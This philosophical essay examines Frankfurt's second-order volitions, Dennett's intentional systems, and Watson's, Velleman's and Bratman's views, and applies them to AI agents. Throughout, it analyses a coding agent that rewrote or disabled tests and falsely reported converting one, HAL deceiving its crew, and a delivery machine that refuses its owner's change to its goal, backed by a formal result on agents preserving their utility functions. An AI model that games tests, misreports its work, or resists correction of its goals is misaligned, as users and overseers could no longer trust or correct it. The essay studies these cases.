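Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a formal counterpart in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), which reappeared with revisions in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He treated preference as a relation between propositions. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so it can stand on either side of a further preference. Let S be the proposition that I smoke and N the proposition that I don't. A reluctant smoker then has two preferences:

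S pref N

(N pref S) pref (S pref N)

The first line means that he prefers smoking to not smoking, and the second means that he would prefer to have the opposite preference. The two lines are consistent because the first ranks two ways of behaving and the second ranks two states of mind. A contented smoker has the same first line and the reverse of the second. A wanton has only the first line, which does not make him indifferent between the two states of mind, since indifference would also rank them.

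The notation does not match Frankfurt's terms exactly. A preference is what remains after someone has weighed competing desires, so a preference for a different preference is close to a second-order volition. But the notation leaves out the physician's wish to feel a craving. He prefers abstaining and prefers to prefer it, so he is represented in the same way as someone who has never thought about the drug. To represent his wish, we need to add the proposition that he feels a craving, and a preference that it be true.

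In the passage that makes up most of *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich adds another level of preference to the smoker's case. The smoker has a preference for smoking and a preference for preferring not to smoke, and he may value the second more than the first. Stanovich calls this ratification, and expects it to push the smoker towards steps such as joining a programme or keeping out of smoky bars. If the smoker instead values his preference for smoking more, he will probably not take those steps, and his wish to be different may itself fade. Stanovich adds that conflicts between levels can unsettle people's first-order preferences and make their choices less consistent. This is one reason humans are often less rational than bees, if being rational means obeying the axioms of utility theory. Consistent choices are therefore no sign that an agent has thought about its preferences,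 and a wanton may find them easier to make.

People also have preferences about others' preferences. *Preference over preferences* mentions parents who wish that their child preferred homework to television. Similarly, an AI company may want its model to prefer honestly reporting a failure to faking a success, and train it accordingly. The company then has a preference about preferences, but the model, like the child, need not have one. Even if the training works perfectly, the model may simply prefer honest reports.

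### Which desires are worth having

A second-order volition does not have to rest on serious judgement. Frankfurt says that it expresses an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference, and that a person may form one capriciously. So someone could, on a whim, want her ambition to prevail over her kindness and still be a person.

Charles Taylor agreed with Frankfurt that persons evaluate their desires, but asked for more in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), also in Watson's anthology. He distinguished weak from strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, wanting something is enough to make it good, and the task is to fit one's desires together. A hungry man evaluates weakly when he puts off lunch because he can then both swim and eat. He gives up eating now only because circumstances prevent him from having everything at once. In strong evaluation, some desires are themselves base, cowardly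 or unworthy. A soldier who is badly tempted to run away may resist because running would be cowardly. This conflict doesn't depend on circumstances, because standing firm against such impulses is part of courage.

Taylor's example of a man who cannot stop eating cake shows that someone can have a second-order volition without judging the worth of his desires. The man might see his struggle as one between dignity and degradation, or someone might persuade him that it is only about cholesterol, trouble climbing stairs and an early heart attack. Either way, he could want his craving not to move him, which would give him a second-order volition and make him a person by Frankfurt's definition. But in the second case he is only calculating which desires will bring him more satisfaction. Taylor calls someone who evaluates only in this way a simple weigher of alternatives, and thinks such a being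 would lack the depth we expect of a friend or a lover.

Taylor also argues that we do not simply choose our strong evaluations. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man in occupied France torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance, and held that he could settle the matter only by choosing. Taylor replies that the choice is agonising because both claims already bind him. If choosing had created them, he could end the dilemma by declaring one void. Taylor sees strong evaluations as attempts to put into words an initially unclear sense of what matters. The words partly shape that sense, so the cake-eater's motive changes when he stops thinking of dignity. But people can also get it wrong, and they are responsible for themselves because they can re-examine their evaluations.

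Taylor stresses that a strong evaluator has a vocabulary of worth. Language models have learned ours, but a model could write "that would be dishonest" in the right places without any sense of what matters for the words to express. A model's reasons for turning down a shortcut would be better evidence of strong evaluation. If it leaves a test file alone only when someone is likely to check, it is treating dishonesty as a drawback, as the hungry man treats missing his swim. Someone who thinks faking a result is unworthy would refuse even when nobody could find out.

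### Are chatbots wantons?

Robison-Greene (2025), in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, argues that AI chatbots are "virtual wantons" because they do not reflect on whether they should give the outputs they do, and their impulses are simply to do what their programming dictates. She also argues that AI does not act for normative reasons. Such reasons depend on what an agent cares about, or would care about if fully informed, and she holds that AI does not care about anything, actually or hypothetically. Since it cannot care about truth, she concludes, it produces what Frankfurt elsewhere called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to whether it is true.

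Robison-Greene asserts the premise that AI cares about nothing but does not test it on any system. She also draws the distinction between first-order and second-order desires differently from Frankfurt. In her example, a woman avoiding sugar wants a slice of cake but has "a second-order desire to refrain from eating the cake". In Frankfurt's sense, the desire to refrain is first-order, and it becomes the object of a second-order desire only if the woman wants it to determine what she does. Robison-Greene also says that a person exhibits personhood when second-order desires succeed in guiding first-order ones, but Frankfurt counts the unwilling addict as a person even though he never succeeds in this.

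It is also doubtful that a wanton must be indifferent to truth. A wanton cannot care about truth in the sense of Frankfurt's later work, which involves endorsing a desire and being ready to keep it alive, but can still have a strong first-order desire to get things right. A small child who insists on correcting a mistake in a story is not indifferent to the truth, even if she has never considered whether she wants to be the sort of person who corrects people. If a chatbot is indifferent to truth, it must be because it lacks this first-order desire.

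To show that chatbots are wantons, one would have to show that they have first-order desires but no second-order volitions. A critic who thinks that a chatbot only continues patterns in text should therefore reject the label as too generous, because something without first-order desires is less than a wanton. Nor does a lack of visible reflection prove that a chatbot has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt points out that some people are kind when they want to be kind, without any forethought or struggle. They have the will they want, but a transcript of their thoughts might not mention it.

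Written self-criticism is weak evidence in the other direction, just as the sentence "I want the tests to pass" is weak evidence of a desire. Stronger evidence would be the system acting to preserve or change its own motives. The willing addict would revive a fading craving, and the unwilling one does all he can to overcome his. A system with second-order volitions should likewise tend to protect or weaken particular motives when it has the chance, even when this hinders its other goals, and without being told to. A general description of how chatbots work can't rule this out for all of them, but we have no reason to assume it of a system that has never done anything of the kind. The claim that present chatbots are wantons is therefore a hypothesis about each system, and Robison-Greene's argument leaves it open.

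The agent that rewrote the test file could fit several of Frankfurt's categories. Suppose it wanted the tests to pass and also wanted to follow the user's instructions, and the stronger desire won. That is a conflict between two first-order desires, which a wanton can have. The agent's careful search for a way to pass doesn't rule out its being a wanton, because wantons can plan.

The agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests, and then disabled them, look more like the unwilling addict. But "I should not do this" could just as well express the weaker of two first-order desires, or no desire at all. The evidence that an agent was unwilling would be stronger if it had asked the user at the start to make the test file read-only because it expected to be tempted later. The physician takes the same kind of precaution. An agent would look more like the willing addict if it left a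 note telling its future sessions to put passing tests above everything else, and restored the note when someone deleted it.

Even these actions might not show a second-order volition. Training might have taught the agent to ask for read-only files because users reward caution, in which case the request would express another first-order desire. To count as a second-order volition, the state behind the request would have to be about the agent's own motives. The agent would have to be able to represent its own desires as desires, which the wanton addict may be unable to do.

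## Beliefs about beliefs and the case of HAL

A system that wants one of its desires to prevail must be able to represent desires as desires. Daniel Dennett worked out when we should attribute such states, first to chess computers and animals, and later to HAL, the computer that kills most of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Intentional systems and their orders

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces what the electricity will do in its circuits. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as its makers intended and follows the program step by step. Dennett thought that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance. She treats the computer as a rational player that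 wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out what such a player would do. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can predict and explain this way an intentional system. He thought that worrying about whether the computer really has beliefs was misplaced, since the predictions are the same whatever we call its states.

This definition is broad enough that Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), applies it to a potted ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner. To distinguish persons from ivy, he looks at how mental states can be about other mental states. A dog that wants its supper has a first-order state. If the dog believes that its owner wants to go to bed, it has a second-order state, because its belief is about a desire. If it intends its owner to believe that it wants to go out, its state is third-order. A higher-order intentional system has states of the second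 order or above, whether they concern its own mind or another's.

The third-order example comes from a letter to Dennett. Peter Ashley was sitting in the only chair his dog was allowed to sleep in, and she whimpered at him without success. She then went to the front door and scratched at it. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have intended him to believe something false, but Dennett came to doubt this. He follows Lloyd Morgan's canon, a rule in psychology against ascribing more of a mind than is needed to explain the behaviour. The dog may only have learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door. That explanation would have failed if she had tried something new, such as growling suspiciously at the window.

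Dennett is more generous to a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest. The bird has not trained the predator to follow, so the trick works only because the predator believes the bird is injured. All birds of the species do this, even when they would do better to stay put. Dennett grants that such rigid behaviour is vastly different from versatile human deceit, but he still calls the bird "as much a second-order Intentional system as any man", because describing it as trying to create a false belief makes sense of what it does.

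### Six conditions for being a person

*Conditions of Personhood* lists six conditions for being a person in the moral sense, someone who is accountable and has rights and duties. The last three depend on higher-order states.

| Condition | States it requires |
|---|---|
| Rationality | First-order |
| Being something to which we ascribe mental states | First-order |
| Being the object of a certain stance | First-order |
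| Being able to reciprocate that stance | Second-order |
| Verbal communication | Third-order |
| A special kind of consciousness | Second-order, about oneself |

The first three go together, because taking the intentional stance towards something means ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it is rational. Reciprocating means taking the same stance towards others.

Dennett relies on Paul Grice's theory of meaning to explain communication. Suppose a man leaves out some china that his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it. He intends her to believe something, but he has not told her anything, because the plan works even if she never realises that he intended it. Someone who says "pass the salt" intends the hearer to recognise that she intends him to pass it, which is a third-order state. People rarely think such intentions through, and Dennett regards them as mostly unconscious,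 a pattern present in what people do.

The sixth condition connects the list with responsibility. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett argues that we can hold someone responsible for an action only if she was aware of what she was doing. Otherwise she could not give her reasons for it, and nobody could argue her out of it. He thinks the kind of self-consciousness a person needs is the ability to question and persuade oneself as others might.

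He does not think the six conditions are sufficient. Strictly interpreted, they describe an ideal that nobody fully meets, and any lower threshold would be arbitrary.

### Deep Blue and HAL

Dennett wrote *Did HAL Commit Murder?* in 1996 for a book about HAL published in 1997. He begins with *mens rea*, the guilty mind that the law requires for murder. *Mens rea* can consist of purposes and beliefs without any feeling of guilt. Dennett thinks that chess computers already have purposes and beliefs in a skeletal form.

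IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. While its king was under fierce attack, Deep Blue captured a stray pawn, having calculated that it had time. Its designers had not found the winning moves and, Dennett says, would never have dared to consider capturing the pawn. He concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov. We can congratulate the designers, as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins.

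Deep Blue seems to have all that a responsible player needs within a game of chess, but only because it can do nothing there that deserves blame. Dennett calls cheating "literally unthinkable" for it. Human players must also consider things outside the game. A grandmaster might have to lose on purpose to save a life, and we might blame one who refused. The coding agent that rewrote the test file is already in the human players' position to a small extent, since cheating was one of its options.

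To cope with that world, Dennett argues, Deep Blue would have to watch its own thinking for bad habits and dead ends. It would have to become a higher-order intentional system, which he considers necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue does monitor itself in one respect, because it keeps track of which lines of play it has already searched and does not search them again. But its designers built this policy in, and Deep Blue has no flexible control over it. It cannot notice themes in its own play, criticise them, or adjust the settings that guide its search. A human player who keeps losing after early exchanges of queens can spot the pattern, ask what is going wrong and stop exchanging them. Deep Blue would carry on until a programmer changed its settings. (Dennett admitted in his 1996 draft that he had not found a good source on how Deep Blue worked.)

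The same difference can arise in a coding agent. If the surrounding software stops every run after fifty commands, that is a fixed policy. If the model writes that it has tried the same repair twice and then changes its approach, the control looks flexible. But training might have taught it to change approach after any two failures, even when a third attempt would obviously work. To distinguish flexible control from a fixed policy, we would have to check whether the model's self-correction varies sensibly with the circumstances.

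HAL appears to have the flexible kind. When it says it has never seen anything quite like a certain problem, it is both reacting to the problem and recognising that it is new. It also mentions stories about the mission that it finds hard to put out of its mind, which requires a belief about its own thoughts. Later it assures the astronaut Dave that it still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission" and wants to help him.

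Dennett places this last speech somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy. He argues that a being able to mean such a thing must also be able to say it without meaning it. A faulty warning light isn't being insincere. To mean what it says, HAL must intend Dave to recognise what it is trying to convey, and a being that can form that intention can also use it to convey something false. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett describes communication as a kind of cooperative manipulation in which the speaker, unlike a deceiver, believes what she is offering the hearer.

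On this view, a coding agent that deletes a test and then claims to have converted it is lying only if it intends the user to believe something false. If it has merely learned that reports of success earn reward, it is like a dog that begs because begging gets it supper. In that case its accurate reports would not be sincere either, since it would produce them for the same reason.

A being that can lie may still not be responsible for what it does. To be responsible, HAL would also need some understanding of human life. Dennett considers whether insanity, brainwashing or duress might excuse HAL. If he were defending HAL in court, he would point out that it thought it was facing something like death.

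Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, doubts that higher-order states are necessary. He imagines a creature called Grundy, which has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs or desires, mistakes human beings for hostile machines, and kills them. Young thinks we would still hold Grundy accountable, since someone has to be punished for the crimes. We would certainly lock Grundy up, but a creature that doesn't know its victims want to live seems more like a dangerous animal than a murderer. Young also points out that an employer can owe damages for an injury that nobody intended. This shows that people can be legally required to pay whatever their state of mind, but not that they deserve blame.

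### Whether higher orders come too cheaply

If successful prediction is enough for ascribing beliefs, it should also be enough for ascribing beliefs about beliefs. Young describes a faulty television that starts working again when its owner shouts at it, because the vibrations happen to fix it. The owner could explain this by saying that the set knows he is angry and is sorry for upsetting him. One could also restate the law of gravity by saying that bodies love each other, know it, and try to please each other by moving closer. Young concludes that Dennett would have to count every object as a higher-order intentional system.

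Dennett had a reply to such cases in *True Believers* (1981). We could predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would not move and chose the beliefs to fit. The gravity story fails in the same way, because its predictions all come from the law that it restates. The television story does make a new prediction, that an angry letter should work as well as a shout if the set cares about its owner's anger, but that prediction is wrong.

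Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, objects that if the ascription depends on what is useful to the observer, a being's moral status could vary from one observer to the next. Psychologists who learned to predict people entirely from the design stance would have no reason to regard them as persons. *True Believers* answers this with Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They could foresee each movement of a broker's finger as he orders 500 shares, but they might miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with much the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions, so Dennett holds that a system's beliefs are objective, even though we can detect them only from the intentional stance.

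The Martian example also helps Dennett defend Lloyd Morgan's canon. Young and Wilson both argue that, if we accept the canon, a mechanical explanation of human behaviour would leave us with no minds at all. But Dennett uses the canon only to choose between explanations that already ascribe beliefs and desires, and the example gives him a reason to keep such explanations even when a mechanical one is available.

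Wilson's best example is a chess machine. Its opponent may do well to assume that it intends her to believe it is planning one attack while it prepares another, which would be a third-order intention. But for a conventional program, a first-order explanation predicts the moves better. The program chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent will find the best reply, so it will not prefer a bluff that works only on someone gullible.

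The bird is a harder case for Dennett. If its rigid trick counts as second-order, we could equally say that Deep Blue believes it has already considered a line of play. That would make Deep Blue a higher-order system, which Dennett denies. So the requirement that Deep Blue fails is flexible control, and having states of a certain order is not enough. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter standard that would help here. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and a physiological description would not show what these have in common. We are justified in attributing beliefs to the animal because they unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. By that standard, neither the bird's one trick nor Deep Blue's one policy would support a second-order ascription.

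### Systems that learned from talk about minds

Language models are a much harder test than televisions, because the intentional stance does help us predict what they will write. But a model's sentence "you probably assumed the tests had passed" is weak evidence of a belief about the user's beliefs, just as "I want the tests to pass" is weak evidence of a desire. Dennett warned in a 2023 essay, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), that the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

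Under his theory, we should look for a simpler explanation that predicts the model's behaviour equally well, including its mistakes. For language models, that explanation is often that the model relies on a shortcut. Learning to talk about minds from people does not disqualify a model, since people also learn this from each other.

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) gave models and adults short stories with true-or-false statements about who thinks what. At the sixth order, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 93 percent right, compared with 82 percent for the adults' majority answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the fifth order, the adults scored 98 percent and GPT-4 scored 82 percent.

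But a question about nested beliefs may not require nested reasoning. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and saw one another watching, the answer is simply where the cake is. In an existing set of such stories, You and colleagues found that only 2.5 percent of the fourth-order questions depended on a separate event for each layer of belief. They found no such questions above the third level of the test that Street and colleagues had used.

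They then wrote stories in which each layer does depend on a different event. When four leading models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5 percent at the first order to 20 percent at the fourth. When the models could reason first, they got about 60 percent of the fourth-order questions right. People got about 7 percent of those questions right, though they could not reread the stories. You and colleagues do not count the respondent's own belief, so their fourth order is Dennett's fifth, well beyond what his conditions for a person require.

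These results suggest that the earlier scores overstated how deeply models track beliefs. The 60 percent score is harder to attribute to shortcuts, although the new questions do not rule out all of them. But the questions are all about what other people believe. Deep Blue fell short because it could not examine itself, and a model could be excellent at tracking what Amy and Ben believe without ever examining how it works.

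Frankfurt requires more than a higher-order state. A poker player who wants her opponent to believe that she expects to win has a third-order state, but she may have no view about whether her love of winning should move her. Dennett counts the layers of mind an agent can represent, while Frankfurt needs only one second-order state, provided it concerns what the agent wants its will to be. Dennett accepts that this requirement is narrower than his own definition of a second-order system. He thinks it matters because someone who tries to change her own desires has to use arguments, threats or bribes on herself, as she would on another person. Changing a desire by taking a pill would not count for him, because it bypasses her reason. Similarly, altering its own weights to weaken its drive to pass tests would not show that a coding agent meets Dennett's standard, but talking itself out of rewriting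 the test file might.

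## Whether a second level makes a motive one's own

Suppose the coding agent wants the tests to pass and also wants to follow the user's instructions, and it wants the desire to follow instructions to be the one that moves it. On Frankfurt's account, this second-order volition makes the desire to follow instructions more truly the agent's own. But the volition is just another thing the agent wants, and it isn't obvious why that want should determine which of the others are the agent's own. Watson raised this problem in "Free Agency" (1975), and Frankfurt kept returning to it for the next two decades.

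### One more contender

The objection has five steps:

1. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
2. An agent can have a desire without caring whether it prevails. Frankfurt's wanton has all his first-order desires in this way.
3. So an agent could have a second-order volition without caring whether it prevails.
4. If she doesn't care, the volition does not make the desire it favours any more her own than that desire's rivals.
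5. So a second-order volition is not enough to make a motive one's own.

The student who is in the pub instead of finishing her essay wants her desire to work to move her, because she admires diligent people. She also wants her desire for company to move her, because she admires carefree people. If she doesn't care which of these second-order desires wins, she is a wanton with respect to them. A third-order desire could favour one of them, but she might not care whether that desire wins either. Watson writes that adding higher desires "is just to increase the number of contenders".

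Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may have no second-order volition, so the student may not be a counterexample. But a second-order desire can lack authority even when it has no rival. Watson describes people who learned as children that divorce is always wrong and still feel an aversion to it, although they see no justification for staying married. The same upbringing could also leave a man wishing for this aversion to stop him whenever he is tempted to leave his marriage. That wish is a second-order volition, but he might regard it as a leftover from childhood.

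### Judging what to do

Watson thinks that Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People usually begin by asking what to do, not by choosing which desire to be moved by. A nurse who discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose may have no desire to report it until she thinks about it. If she decides that she ought to report it, because other patients could be at risk, she will also want to be moved by her desire to report it rather than by her wish to avoid a quarrel. The risk to patients is her reason for both. Her second-order volition follows from a first-order judgement about what to do, and has no authority apart from that judgement.

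Watson calls this kind of judging valuing, and distinguishes it from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He gives the injury no value at all, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Valuing and desiring differ in where a want comes from, since people can want the same thing in both ways. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, or because she thinks she should keep up her strength.

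Watson takes the distinction from Plato and contrasts it with David Hume's view of reason. On Hume's view, reason works out which action will probably best satisfy a given ranking of outcomes, while on Plato's it also helps to set the ranking. An agent therefore has a valuational system, which produces her judgements about what to do, and a motivational system, which consists of whatever moves her to act. She is unfree when her motives lead her to act against her values.

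Watson argues that an agent's values make up the standpoint from which she judges everything else, so they are not just one more set of contenders. She can reject some of her values, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left.

This is a better account of the nurse, but it has trouble with other cases. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later conceded that people may freely do something because it is fun or thrilling, without thinking it best. So a motive can be someone's own even when her values favour something else. The philosopher David Lewis, according to the same notes, identified what we value with what we desire to desire. If Lewis was right, the two accounts are the same, and Watson's objection applies to his own view. Watson has to say that valuing is more than desiring to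 desire, and he admits that it is hard to say what more it involves. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles that she would put forward, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life.

A person might be estranged from her values, as she might be from a second-order desire. A woman who has left a strict church may find that she still considers idleness a sin. Watson can reply that a standard she has disowned is no longer one of her values. But then he needs to explain what disowning a standard is, which is close to the question he started with.

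Eleonore Stump combines the two views in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988). She keeps Frankfurt's levels, but adds that a second-order volition exists only if the agent's intellect represents the first-order volition as good under some description. This ties second-order volitions to judgement, as Watson wanted. However, by "intellect" she means only the agent's computing faculty, and its reasoning can be unconscious, hasty or even invalid.

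### Commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt had already seen in 1971 that his levels could go on forever. He answered that a person can identify decisively with a first-order desire, such as the desire to concentrate on her work. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no question about them remains. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it means only that she refuses to go any higher. If the commitment is more than a refusal, then it is what makes the desire her own, which the second-order desire was supposed to do. People can also commit themselves to a course of action without having any view about their desires.

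In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that a person can stop questioning her desires without stopping arbitrarily. Someone who adds up a column of figures may check the sum several times. She could go on for ever, but she accepts the answer once she is confident that further checks would agree with it. Similarly, a person can stop questioning her desires once she has no real doubt left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, accepting a desire in this sense does not require approving of it or thinking it important.

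The comparison with adding up figures helps Frankfurt less than it seems to. The figures have a correct total whatever the person feels, and her confidence in her answer is reasonable because checking tends to find that total. For a decision about desires to be reasonable in the same way, there must be something for it to get right, such as whether the desire is worth acting on. In that case her judgement of worth makes the desire her own, as Watson says. If there is nothing to get right, her confidence is only an absence of doubt, which a drug could also produce.

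A wholehearted person in Frankfurt's sense may have conflicting desires, but she sides fully with one and rejects the other as external to her. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, compares this with Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The patient insisted that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him, and Freud traced his illness to the way he had cut them off from his love. Frankfurt recommends consciously rejecting a desire, not repressing it, but Velleman thinks any form of rejection would have harmed the patient, who needed to accept the hatred as part of himself. Whether or not Velleman is right about the psychology, the case suggests that a motive can still be someone's own after they reject it.

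Frankfurt's reply in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) does stop the regress. A person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in favour of it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no tendency to change how things stand. Because this is the absence of a tendency, not a further desire or judgement, it adds nothing at a higher level for her to endorse.

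But people can lack any tendency to change because they are exhausted or depressed, or have never considered an alternative. Frankfurt therefore adds that the satisfaction must come from the person's understanding of her own state of mind. This excludes someone who has never thought about her state of mind, but not someone who understands it fully and is too exhausted to object. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt against critics who want him to supply a standard of worth, because he aimed to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. But the exhausted person is passive, so she is a problem even for that aim.

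Frankfurt also came to think that some motives are a person's own because she cannot act against them and cannot want to be able to. His example is Agamemnon, who has to choose between his daughter and his army and, whichever he betrays, is no longer the man he was. Velleman replies that the legend makes sense only if the man who sacrificed his daughter is the same man whose wife later murders him for it. He also points out that someone can firmly control himself while acting on motives that are not deeply his, as when he laughs because others expect it. So even if people had an unchangeable core, acting from it would not be the same as governing oneself.

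### Policies, and a motive that nobody can disown

Michael Bratman starts from intentions instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely accept that intentions are not just combinations of desires and beliefs, and Bratman's work on planning is one of the main sources for this view. An intention settles what one will do, so that one can plan around it. A policy is a general intention about situations that recur. In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), Bratman argues that some policies concern which desires to treat as reasons. For example, a manager might still want revenge but have a policy of giving that desire no weight when she decides whom to promote.

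A policy is more than another competing motive because it shapes how the manager deliberates and connects what she does this year with what she did last year and plans to do next year. Bratman thinks this role gives the policy the authority to count as her own standpoint, provided that none of her other policies conflicts with it. A higher-level attitude without that role would not have this authority. But a stable policy may still be a bad one. A policy of treating revenge as an excellent reason for acting could organise the manager's life just as well. So Bratman may have explained what makes a motive hers, but not whether she has considered if it is worth having.

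Velleman's own solution is in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His remarks become sharper, they quarrel, and the friendship ends. Later he realises that old grievances had made him want to end the friendship, and that he had chosen his words to do so. A desire and a belief caused what he said, as the standard theory of action requires, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, not he. Velleman asks what the standard theory leaves out.

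Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, sets out Velleman's answer. Velleman looks for a motive that plays the part of the agent. It cannot be a motive that the agent could examine and reject, because whatever did the examining would have a better claim to be the agent. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he also describes as a desire to do what makes sense to oneself. Someone who asks whether to give up this desire is looking for reasons to keep it or drop it, so the desire is already moving her. She could get rid of it only if she stopped deliberating.

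Speaks objects that Velleman conflates acting for reasons with acting for the best reasons. If the desire he proposes is only to act for some reason, an agent plausibly cannot lose it and remain an agent. But that desire does not help her choose between staying in the pub and finishing the essay, since there are reasons for both. A desire to act for the best reasons would help her choose, but she can lose it and still be an agent. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby rejects the search for a part of the mind that plays the agent's role. She thinks the problem arises only because the standard theory replaced the agent with a series of mental causes.

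Even if Hornsby is right, one feature of Velleman's proposal matters for machines. The desire to act for reasons operates whenever someone deliberates, at any level, rather than being the top level of a hierarchy of desires. It can turn her against any of her particular aims.

### Three controllers in a stack

An engineer can build as many levels as she likes. Suppose one controller keeps an office at a set temperature, normally 20 degrees. A second lowers the setting to 17 whenever electricity costs more than 30 cents a unit. A third lowers the second controller's price limit to 25 cents if the month's bill is on course to exceed 500 euros.

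The extra controllers are useful because the heating now responds to prices and bills. But the 500-euro figure is just as fixed as the 20-degree figure was when the office had only one controller. The engineer could add another controller to adjust the 500 euros, but that controller would need a fixed figure of its own. None of the controllers can consider whether saving money is worth making the staff cold.

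The supervising controller overrides the one below it only because the engineer connected them that way. If she reversed the connection, the lower controller would override the supervising one, and neither setting would be better or worse than before. She could also replace all three with one controller that takes in the temperature, the price and the bill, and always gives the heater the same command the three would have given. So the number of levels need not affect what the system does.

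The controllers can test a theory about desires even though they have none, because giving them desires would not change the result. If each controller wanted to keep to its own figure, the highest want would still prevail because of the wiring, and nothing in the system would have assessed it. Being able to control a motive is therefore not the same as having the authority to judge it.

### A delivery machine that keeps its goal

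Now take a machine that can predict how its own goals affect what it does. It delivers parcels, and it values nothing except the number delivered. Its owner offers to alter it so that it values quiet streets instead. The machine makes this forecast for the coming week:

| Goal for the week | Parcels delivered | Hours of quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, as now | 100 | 10 |
| Quiet streets | 40 | 60 |

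By its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 40. So it refuses the alteration.

This machine meets Frankfurt's definition as written. It has a desire to deliver parcels, if it has desires at all. It represents that desire as something that could move it, compares it with another that could move it instead, and wants the desire to deliver parcels to be the one that does. Frankfurt places no restriction on the basis for a second-order volition, so it doesn't matter if the machine wants this only as a means to delivering more parcels. If the goal began to fade, the machine would try to restore it, as the willing addict would try to restore his craving.

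But the machine has never assessed whether delivering parcels is a goal worth having, because it judged the goal by the goal itself. A machine that began by valuing quiet would compare 60 with 10 and refuse the opposite alteration for the same reason. Any goal whose success depends on the machine's continuing to pursue it would pass this review. The delivery machine judges a desire only by how many parcels it will produce, so it has much of a wanton's outlook even though it has a second-order volition, as a person does.

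Frankfurt's later conditions don't exclude the machine either. It is decisive, has no conflicting desires, and is satisfied with its goal after comparing it with an alternative. It even passes Stump's test, since its computing faculty represents the desire for parcels as good under the description "leads to more deliveries". If it also has a standing policy of counting only parcels as reasons, it seems to have what Bratman asks for. On Watson's account, its values and motives could never conflict, but this does not show that it has values. Watson says that God and animals also lack such conflict, since God is motivated only by his judgement, and animals only by appetite and perhaps passion.

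### When a machine will keep its goal

A machine can protect its goal without reflecting on it, but only if it calculates in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove this for an idealised agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, the agent acts in the world and can also choose its next utility function, the rule that scores each outcome between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, giving later scores less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before.

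Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

| Design | Judges the future by | Predicts that it will act on | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Present or future way of choosing | Has an incentive to adopt a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present way of choosing | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The way of choosing it will really have | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

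Suppose the delivery machine is hedonistic and expects an average score of 0.6 at every step from delivering parcels. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. Giving itself a goal that scores every outcome as 1 would raise the total to 10, so it will change its goal and may stop delivering anything. An ignorant machine overlooks how the alteration would affect its later choices, so it predicts 100 parcels whether or not it accepts. It might accept and then deliver 40. Of the three, only the realistic machine compares the 100 parcels it would deliver unaltered with the 40 it would deliver after the alteration.

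For the realistic design, the main theorem can be written as

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here h is what has happened so far, π₁ is the agent's original way of choosing, and πₜ is its way of choosing at step t, after any changes to itself. Q₁ is the total score it expects from an action, judged by its original goal. The equation means that however the agent has changed itself, its actions score as well by the original goal as those it would have chosen originally. The proof is by induction on t. The agent starts by choosing optimally by its original goal. If it still does so at some step, it will not adopt a new way of choosing that would do worse in some possible situation, because that would lower the expected total. So it will also choose optimally at the next step and every later one.

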